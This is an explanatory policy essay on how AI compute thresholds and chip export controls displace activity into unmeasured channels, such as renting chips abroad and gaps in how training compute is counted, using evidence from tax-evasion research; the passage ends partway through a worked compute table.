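# How Regulatory Limits on AI Shift Activity to Where It Is Not Measured

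## What AI rules measure and how activity moves out of their reach

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by what they can measure or record, such as the number of calculations used to train a model, the speed of a chip, or the country listed on a customs form. Officials use these measures as proxies for dangers they cannot observe directly, and a company can sometimes change the measure without changing the danger.

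US controls on AI chips are a well-documented case of displacement, in which a rule moves an activity out of the measured channel without ending it. The US government restricts exports to China of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, and Chinese companies have turned to renting the same chips in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 more. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. US officials were counting chips that went to China, so their count left out the chips that Chinese companies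 used abroad.

### Training, compute and clusters

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the text well. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of examples and rewards it for good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to prompts. One reply takes far less calculation than a training run, but over the life of a popular model, inference can take several orders of magnitude more calculation than training, as the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out.

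The same article says post-training takes far less compute than pre-training. That was true of models at the time, but developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. This matters for drafting rules because estimates of "training compute" typically cover only the final pre-training run.

"Compute" commonly refers to both an amount of calculation and the hardware that does it. The unit of amount is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. People who write about the law confuse the amount with the speed. For example, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, defines the compute that went into a model as a number of operations per second.

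A developer can estimate the total before a run starts, from a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: about two for the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to correct the parameter. Which parameters to include in N is partly a choice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts only those in the model's linear layers, and for models that use a fraction of their parameters for each token, engineers count only that fraction.

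PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example from the EU's guidelines of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is the figure in the guidelines.

The European Commission (2025) also describes a second method in its annex, which estimates computation from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their speed. In another of its examples, a developer uses 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, for a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the total at full speed would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's figure therefore implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed, which is normal because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

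They wait because no single chip can train a large model in a useful time. A cluster is a set of chips with network links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan for one in Malaysia that Aolani Cloud would run and ByteDance would use. It would have 500 racks of 72 chips, or 36,000 chips, and could cost more than $2.5 billion. If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that, the cluster would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for its most capable class of models, in three or four days. INF Tech's 2,300 rented chips would need about seven weeks. Tan considers that rental enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too small to train new ones, which suggests that training a frontier model now takes far more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

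An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence and how it will judge applications. How it judges them can matter as much as which chips need a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review, so exporters still needed a licence but now had some prospect of getting one. A sale to a company operating inside the United States falls outside this system because it is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign.

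### Three kinds of rule

A reporting duty requires a developer to report to a regulator once a count passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act is the main current example, though California and New York now also have compute thresholds. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale, and the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Officials count operations, but they are worried about a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human oversight.

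Inferring a model's danger from its training compute takes several steps, some better supported than others. More compute, with more data and parameters, lowers a model's prediction error smoothly, and this relationship is well studied. Lower error brings more practical ability, but unevenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Critics argue that such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring. Greater ability plausibly brings more potential for harm in general, but this is weak evidence of how dangerous any one model is.

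Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends training compute as a measure partly because it is hard to game. He argues that a developer can tune a model to a benchmark, but that cutting compute usually makes the model weaker and therefore less dangerous. Heim limits this argument to a given architecture and algorithm, and algorithms improve over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute for language models every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, even if no developer tried to evade the threshold. Both papers conclude that a threshold should only trigger a closer look.

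Export controls on chips depend on the chip's performance, the country it is going to and, increasingly, who owns the buyer. Under BIS (2026) guidance, a licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. The controls are meant to prevent a rival state from building AI for its military and for surveillance. These criteria measure that danger less directly than the EU's measure captures the danger it addresses. A chip becomes a military capability only with data, engineers, electricity and time, and anyone with login access can use it remotely.

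Prior approval means that somebody must get permission before starting an activity. Export licences are a form of it, so the two kinds overlap, but approval can also depend on who runs an operation and for whom. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the newest example, a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule measures the computing capacity made available to a class of customers, and the danger is the same as for exported chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes an older scheme. From October 2024, BIS could vet a foreign data centre once for its physical and digital security, after which US exporters could ship to it without a separate licence each time. Officials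 examined the site's defences because they feared that chips or computing power would leak from it to somebody else.

### Avoidance, evasion, relocation and technical change

A count can fall, or fail to rise, for quite different reasons, and a regulator who confuses them will choose the wrong remedy.

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, as the Chinese firms did when they rented chips. "Loophole" may be the wrong word for this, because it is doubtful that the people who wrote the rule meant to stop it. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules allowed such clouds by design (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). Tan also suspects the gap was deliberate, since it kept customers for American technology and may have let US intelligence see what Chinese developers were doing.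 By November, however, BIS (2026) was presenting its new rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing the chip restrictions through such remote computing.

Evasion is breaking a rule and hiding the breach. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went on to China. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that nobody has been convicted. Separately from the case, it cites procurement records showing that a Chinese university on a US export blacklist bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026.

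The line between avoidance and evasion is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a company that thinks it is legally avoiding a rule may later learn that the agency considers its conduct a violation. Tan called the overseas rentals "perfectly legal" in May. The November rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable.

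Relocation moves the activity itself to a place the rule does not reach. It may be lawful or unlawful, so it can overlap with either of the other two categories. Under ByteDance's plan for Malaysia, which is both relocation and avoidance, the computing happens abroad while the company stays in China. Relocation is a separate category because it needs a different remedy. A country can close a gap in a definition by redrafting its own rule, but to follow an activity abroad it needs either help from other governments or some control over what happens there, such as through conditions on chips it has exported. Companies may also relocate before a rule exists. AsiaOne reports that in early November Chinese firms were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that Washington was about to restrict it.

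Better algorithms and commercial decisions about what kind of model to build lower the quantity a rule measures, even when developers are not responding to the rule. This is not displacement, because the rule did not cause the change, but it can still leave a threshold in the wrong place.

A laboratory may fall under a threshold because it trains a smaller model to save money. For example, it might first plan a model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. By the 6ND formula, the run would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. If the laboratory instead trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold. Each word the smaller model produces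 costs about a third as much, and with millions of users that saving soon exceeds the amount spent on training. The practice is common. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes developers training small models on more tokens than the usual ratio for this reason.

The savings on inference suggest that the laboratory would have made the same choice without the threshold, so it has probably done nothing that calls for a response. A run that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with no technical reason to stop there, would look like avoidance. Many such runs from many laboratories would be bunching, which is an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a line. It would be evasion if the laboratory trained the larger model and under-reported the tokens, and relocation if it trained that model and offered it only outside the EU.

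The laboratory's motive does not determine whether the threshold still works, however. If 20 tokens per parameter was the best use of the compute budget, the smaller model is somewhat weaker than the planned one, because the laboratory used less compute with the same methods. Both the compute count and the danger then fell, as Heim's argument predicts. But if the laboratory made up the difference with a better algorithm, or by training on a stronger model's answers, the public faces an equally capable model with a lower compute count. A regulator would have no misconduct to punish but would still need to change the measure.

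### Measures and their substitutes

The table lists each quantity that regulators count, or might count, with the main uncounted substitute for it. A company can combine several of these substitutes.

| Measured quantity | Aim of the rule | Main unmeasured substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in pre-training | Find models capable enough to do large-scale harm | Compute in post-training and inference |
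| Compute in a single training run | Find the same models before their release | Several runs that build on one another |
| Compute a developer spends on its own model | Find the same models, whoever makes them | Distillation from another developer's model |
| Performance of a single chip | Keep the strongest hardware from a rival state | Larger numbers of chips below the limit |
| Declared destination of a shipment | Keep controlled chips out of a country | Diversion through third countries |
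| Chips that cross a border | Deny a country's companies computing power | Remote access |
| Headquarters of the buyer | Deny chips to companies under a rival state's influence | Intermediaries with headquarters elsewhere |
| Public release of a model | Check a model before it can do harm | Use inside the company |

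## Forecasting who will move: methods and evidence from tax

A regulator setting a compute threshold needs some idea beforehand of which developers will change their plans in response, and how. Economists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly with tax records, because tax codes contain many thresholds and tax authorities keep data on everyone who faces them.

### Why activity moves

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. If the employer pays for results on a measured task, the worker puts more effort into it and less into the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and may get less of everything else. The model can therefore explain why some employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their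 workers respond strongly to incentives. The strong response is part of the reason, because it takes effort away from the unmeasured tasks.

A regulator usually does the opposite and makes the measured activity more expensive, but the same reasoning applies. Developers do less of what the regulator measures and more of whatever replaces it, and how much they shift depends on how good the replacement is.

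Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, applied similar reasoning to banks. A financial rule that constrains firms puts those inside the regulated sector at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business flows out. Goodhart thought this would affect many reform proposals, including one of his own and "narrow banking", which would confine deposit-taking banks to very safe assets. A regulator who sees no movement therefore can't assume the rule is working. There may be no good substitute for the regulated activity, or the rule may cost firms so little that nobody bothers to avoid it.

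### The choice at a threshold

A simple model gives a first forecast. Suppose a training run of C FLOP is worth a ln C dollars to a developer, where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a dollar amount that reflects how much the developer gains from compute. Under this formula every doubling of compute adds the same value, so returns diminish. Let T be the threshold, F the cost of complying with the duties above it, and p the price of one FLOP. A developer that planned a run larger than T and goes ahead with it ends up with:

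a ln C − pC − F

If it trims the run to T, it gets:

a ln T − pT

(Strictly, the run has to stop just short of T.) Trimming is better when:

F > a ln(C/T) − p(C − T)

The first term on the right is the value the developer gives up, and the second is what it saves on compute. If a = $100 million and F = $5 million, and we ignore the saving for now, the developer trims only if ln(C/T) is below 0.05, which means the planned run is less than about 5% above the threshold. Under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ would trim it. A developer planning 1.1 × 10²⁵ would lose about $9.5 million in value to avoid a $5 million cost, so it would go ahead with the run and comply.

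Ignoring the saving on compute makes sense for a developer whose chips would otherwise sit idle, but it is a poor assumption for one that pays by the hour. That developer would plan to add compute until the last dollar spent brought in just one dollar of value, so trimming the run slightly would cost it almost nothing. In the model, its planned compute bill then equals a, and trimming is worthwhile for planned runs up to about 40% above T. A developer that planned a run 39% above T, for example, would lose about $33 million of value by trimming but save about $28 million on compute, for a net loss just under the $5 million cost of compliance.

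The ratio of F to a determines who moves. Again ignoring the saving, a $5 million duty affects only runs planned up to 0.5% above the threshold if a is $1 billion, but runs up to 28% above it if a is $20 million. A fixed compliance cost therefore mostly moves smaller developers whose planned runs are near the threshold. A frontier laboratory has little reason to train a weaker model to avoid paperwork, although it may still look for a less expensive way to avoid the requirement.

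Under a ban, a developer can no longer pay F to cross T, so every developer with plans above T must give up the extra value or find another route. If a is still $100 million, a developer that planned a run ten times the threshold would lose about $230 million of value, or about $140 million after the saving on compute. It would pay up to $140 million to relocate the run, rent chips abroad or exploit a gap in the definition. Under the reporting duty, it would have paid at most $5 million for any of these, because it could comply for that price. Turning a duty into a ban therefore gives the developers with the biggest plans the strongest reason to move, and makes routes that cost a lot to set up worth using.

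### How much of a fall is real

The displacement rate, d, is the activity that reappears elsewhere divided by the activity that leaves the measured channel. If L is the amount that leaves, the net reduction is:

(1 − d) × L

Suppose an export rule cuts a country's yearly imports of controlled chips from 100,000 to 40,000, and its companies respond by renting 45,000 similar chips abroad. Then L is 60,000, d is 0.75 and the net reduction is 15,000 chips. A customs official would report a 60% cut, but the companies' access to new chips would have fallen by only 15%.

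Both parts of the fraction are hard to measure. An analyst has to estimate what imports would have been without the rule to know how much left, and has to look in the right places to know how much reappeared. If investigators found only 20,000 of the rented chips, they would put d at 0.33 and credit the rule with a net reduction of 40,000. An estimate based on only one or two destinations is therefore a minimum. Both amounts also need to be in the same unit, preferably computing capacity, since companies may replace a few fast chips with many slow ones.

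### The bunching estimator

When a rule applies above a threshold, analysts can sometimes estimate how people respond to the rule from how cases are distributed around the threshold. An analyst with a tax authority's data on everyone's reported income, for example, sorts the incomes into narrow bins, each as wide as 1% of the threshold, and counts the people in each bin. She then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold, where the rule may have changed the counts. The curve, extended across the gap, estimates how many people would have been in each of those bins without the rule.

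Say the curve predicts 10 people per bin around the threshold, but the bin just below it holds 40 and each bin just above it holds 4. There are 30 extra people below the line and 6 missing from each bin above. The extra people must have come from above the line, so the analyst extends the excluded range upward until the missing people add up to 30. That takes five bins, so the people who moved furthest came from about 5% above the threshold. A model of the choice converts that distance into a cost. In the compute model above, without the saving, a 5% distance would imply that F was about 5% of a. Finally, the analyst repeats the procedure on many random resamples of the data to estimate the margin of error.

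The four people who remain in each bin above the line also need explaining, because the simple model predicts that nobody will be there. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) used people like these to measure how often taxpayers fail to respond. It drew on administrative records from Pakistan, where income tax jumped at certain cutoffs, which economists call notches. If a person's tax bill rises by 10,000 rupees at a cutoff, someone who earns 5,000 rupees more than the cutoff takes home less than someone who earns exactly the cutoff. No one who understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income would choose to earn just above the cutoff.

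The bunching below the cutoffs was large and sharp, yet most taxpayers in the ranges where they were plainly losing money had not moved. Kleven and Waseem used these two facts to estimate how taxpayers would have responded if all of them had been able to. The underlying sensitivity of earnings to tax rates was modest, but the estimated response was extremely large, mainly because of the size of the jump in tax at each cutoff. Duties that begin in full at a compute threshold are also notches, so they could produce a lot of bunching among developers who care only moderately about the cost.

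Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, studied French companies, which become subject to many labour laws when they reach 50 employees. They used data on all firms from 1995 to 2007, and a model in which managers' ability determines how large their firms grow, to estimate how large firms would have been without the laws. They concluded that the cost of the laws was equivalent to that of a 2.3% variable tax on labour.

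A regulator cannot tell from a histogram alone whether a company that reports 49 employees stopped hiring or stopped reporting new hires. The distinction matters for AI because a training run reported below a threshold uses less compute only if the developer actually stopped it there, rather than falsifying the log.

### Better measurement and its offsets

Ecuador provides a nearly pure case of changed reporting. In 2011 and 2012, its tax authority compared companies' declared revenue with other records, such as what their customers said they had bought, and sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that appeared to have declared too little. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10–20% of these companies filed an amended return. Those that corrected their revenue after learning the authority's figure added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and over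 a third of amending companies matched the figure exactly. But they also raised their claimed costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

At those rates, a company caught hiding $100,000 of revenue would declare $93,000 more revenue and about $89,000 more costs, adding less than $4,000 to its taxable profit, so d was 0.96. The notices concerned past years, so no company could have changed its actual business in response. The most common adjustment was to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not easily check. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that companies watched their reported profit rate because they knew it helped to trigger audits. An AI regulator who audits one line of a compute report might expect similar offsetting changes in nearby lines.

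Some bank depositors responded to new measurement by moving their money. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies told each tax haven to sign at least 12 treaties for exchanging bank information or face sanctions. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, and these did nothing for the countries losing tax. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, think the havens were probably just trying to reach 12. A full network would have needed about 11,000 treaties, so depositors still had many places to move their money.

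Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential quarterly figures on bank deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%, while French deposits grew in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the campaign for such treaties began, total deposits in havens were unchanged. That suggests a displacement rate close to 1, although the data combine household and company deposits and do not identify the owners of shell companies.

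The treaties were also weak because they let tax authorities ask only about named people whom they already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Many depositors may have left their money where it was because they saw little risk of being caught.

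Governments then agreed on a stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks report the accounts of foreign residents every year, and tax authorities pass the information to the account holders' home countries without waiting for a request. The standard covers financial assets but not property. In *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) looked for the missing money in the register of properties that foreign companies buy in England and Wales.

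The register names the country where a company is incorporated but not its owner. Bomare and Le Guern Herry used leaked files, including the Panama Papers, to work out which havens mainly served residents of countries that were joining the new system. Property purchases through those havens had tracked purchases through other havens for 14 years, then rose sharply above them. They estimate that the new system pushed £16–19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016. Extrapolating that estimate worldwide implies that 24–27% of the money that left havens because of the system went into property.

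That rate covers displacement to only one destination. Some of the other money returned home under tax amnesties, but some probably went to the United States or into trusts, so the full rate was probably higher by an unknown amount. The estimate is also rough, because the register gives a price for only 36% of purchases and Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2025) had to predict the rest in *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate*. They still found that offshore investors had replaced financial assets with property.

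### When most escape routes close

The newest evidence is more encouraging for regulators. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) links the roughly 650,000 reports that foreign banks send to Denmark each year to tax and bank-transfer records for the whole Danish population. It estimates that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. About 40% of the wealth that would have stayed hidden returned to Denmark, owners began to declare another 20%, and a further 10% was still undeclared but now visible to the tax authority. For accounts that people held directly, the plausible range for the share of the gap closed was 56–95%.

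To find out what the reporting system missed, Boas and colleagues identified Danes who had transferred money to or from their own foreign account in two successive years. Even after they allowed for reports that the authority had received but could not match to a person, foreign banks appeared to have sent nothing for about 30% of these people. Those with no reports tended to have smaller accounts. Denmark cannot easily audit or fine banks in other countries, such as Singapore, that fail to report.

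The 70% figure could leave out wealth that was moved into property. To calculate how much wealth would have stayed hidden, Boas and colleagues started from the accounts that banks reported, the accounts that banks missed and the money brought back to Denmark. A Dane who emptied a secret account to buy a flat in London would not appear in any of these. However, an independent estimate for directly held accounts, projected forward from 2007, was 27 billion kroner, close to the 30 billion from their own method, so a very large omission is unlikely.

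Other recent work also suggests that people do not always find another way to hide their assets. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) found that Norwegians who became wealthy after automatic exchange began were much less likely to move money to offshore banks, and that those who did made no greater use of complex ownership structures. Britain later required foreign companies that own property to disclose who is behind them. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found that this reduced purchases through offshore companies, with no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious domestic ones, though some owners still stayed hidden.

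*Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that households worldwide held about 7% of their financial wealth offshore throughout the period from 2001 to 2023. This is consistent with the Danish result, because a person who declares a Swiss account still has money in Switzerland. But Switzerland's share of offshore wealth has fallen since 2006, while the shares of Asian centres, Britain and the United States have grown. The United States, which has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and sends other countries only limited information, now holds an estimated 44% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth. Automatic exchange also misses 37% of the offshore wealth owned by people in sub-Saharan Africa and 48% of that owned by people in the Middle East and North Africa, often because their governments cannot meet the requirements for joining.

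Even where countries take part, the reports are incomplete. Boas, Collin and colleagues estimate in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that the reports cover 38% to 93% of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data. The 70% figure therefore describes what a rich country with a capable tax authority can achieve.

The minority of depositors who reacted to the 2009 treaties mostly moved their money to other havens, while Danes who reacted to automatic exchange mostly brought theirs home or declared it. Wider coverage probably explains much of this difference, because by 2018 every large financial centre had agreed to share information, but it cannot explain all of it, since the reports had also become automatic.

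### What carries over to AI

The mechanisms in these studies should carry over to AI better than the numbers. Carrillo and colleagues had data on about 88,500 companies, so one unusual company hardly affected the average. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a decision by one of them could move the displacement rate from near zero to near one. These companies also have lawyers and plan their training runs well ahead, so the inattention that kept most Pakistani taxpayers from responding will do much less to stop them from avoiding an AI threshold. But a regulator with so few companies to watch can question each of them directly.

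Technical change makes it harder to know what would have happened without a rule. Economists studying taxes can often assume that incomes would have been distributed smoothly and changed slowly. In AI, the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, and developers keep changing how they divide compute between training and inference, so a cluster of models below a threshold might have appeared even without the rule.

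State backing is probably the biggest difference from tax. Denmark's success depended on governments that agreed to report on their own banks' customers, and China has no comparable reason to help the United States find chips that Chinese companies use. The countries in between, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, are more like the tax havens of 2009, because they profit from the business that a rule drives out but also have something to lose if a powerful government threatens them. Computing capacity is also slower to move than money, since a depositor can empty an account in a day but a new data centre takes far longer to build. The first companies to move will therefore tend to rent existing capacity.

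A bunching test on published training-compute data is not feasible today. If analysts had figures for 200 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, only about two would fall within 5% above the EU's threshold. Even if both developers cut their compute to stay below it, nobody could distinguish the result from chance. About 15 models would fall within 40% above the threshold, which might be enough if the figures were exact. But outsiders often have to estimate compute from a model's size, training data or hardware, and an error of a factor of two could move a model across that entire range. Developers also choose what to publish. If those above the threshold withhold their figures and those below it do not, the data will show bunching even if no developer changed its training runs.

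Regulators could do better with confidential data, but the EU's notification duty alone will not supply enough of it. Providers must notify the AI Office only when a model passes the threshold, and a bunching test also needs data on training runs that stayed below it.

Until such data exist, the regulator has to forecast each developer's response separately. It estimates the size of each developer's planned run and what the compute is worth to that developer, then compares the cost of complying with the cost of every other option. A laboratory that plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has an a of $500 million would lose more than $200 million, net of savings on compute, by cutting the run to the EU's threshold, so it will not do that to avoid a $5 million duty. It might well use a gap in the definition of a training run if that let it avoid the duty for $2 million.

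## Choosing what to measure in a model

Whether a developer can find such a gap depends on which calculations the law counts toward its threshold. The EU and several American states measure computation in FLOP, but they set different thresholds and count different work toward them.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to a 2025 study by Heim and three co-authors for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, the provider must then notify the Commission,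 evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier duties, chiefly to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the drafters raised that figure from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill in response to opponents. In the final text, *California SB 53* (2025),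 the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training-cost test. Legislators then amended it to follow California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of these laws. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

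The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no federal compute threshold for models is in force.

Congress is considering several AI proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for AI legislation and add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors. Two rival proposals go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how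 fast capabilities grow. Either would give developers a much stronger reason to look for gaps than a reporting requirement does.

### What goes into the total

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos examine four techniques that can reduce training compute while preserving or improving a model's capabilities: fine-tuning, reuse of earlier models, model expansion and heavy use of compute during inference. They want legislators to close these gaps in the law's definitions. For the first three, that largely means counting the compute used for an earlier model towards the total for any model built from it. Inference needs a different remedy because it happens after training.

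Europe and California both count the compute that the original developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act's preamble includes all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model.

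Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for another general-purpose model.

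This one-third rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to a model. But the allowance grows with the compute used to train the original model. A company could spend 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP modifying a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ to train without becoming a provider, although a model trained from scratch with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be well over the EU's threshold. SB 53 has no such fraction, and its wording is unclear about whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's 10²⁶ FLOP model has "trained" a frontier model itself.

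Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, notes that the EU counts the compute used to generate it and that Executive Order 14110 did not. SB 53's list does not mention it. Generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

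Reuse means starting a new model from the parameters of an old one. If the same company does this, the EU's guidelines treat the later development as part of the same model's life, so the model's total training compute keeps growing. If a different company does it, the one-third rule applies. Distillation, or training a student model on a stronger model's outputs, raises the separate question of whether to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

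In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, enlarges it by adding or copying parts of the network, and continues training. The enlarged model keeps much of what the small one learned, so it needs less compute than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Suppose training the small model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the enlarged one took another 7 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the EU's threshold, but a developer that counted only the compute used after the enlargement would report a figure 30% below the threshold. The word "cumulative" in the AI Act supports counting both. SB 53 has a similar effect if the enlargement is a "material modification", as it surely should be.

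None of these laws counts the compute a model uses to answer its users. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, two for each parameter. A 500-token reply therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a reply take about 10¹⁶. The longer reasoning can make the same model much better at hard problems without adding to its training compute.

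Legislators can't fix this by adding inference to the total. If the model gave a billion short replies a day, it would use 10²³ FLOP daily and pass 10²⁵ in 100 days. The law would then cover a harmless chatbot just because many people used it. A limit on the compute available for a single task would be closer to what matters, but regulators would need to see how customers use the model.

### One model, several totals

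In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which a larger model generated, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates a trillion tokens of answers and is trained on them, while a separate reward model scores the answers. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes six, so together they take about eight.

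| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 150 billion × 8 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 150 billion × 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the synthetic data with a 500-billion-parameter model | 2 × 500 billion × 2 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| Grading answers with a 50-billion-parameter reward model | 2 × 50 billion × 1 trillion | 0.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
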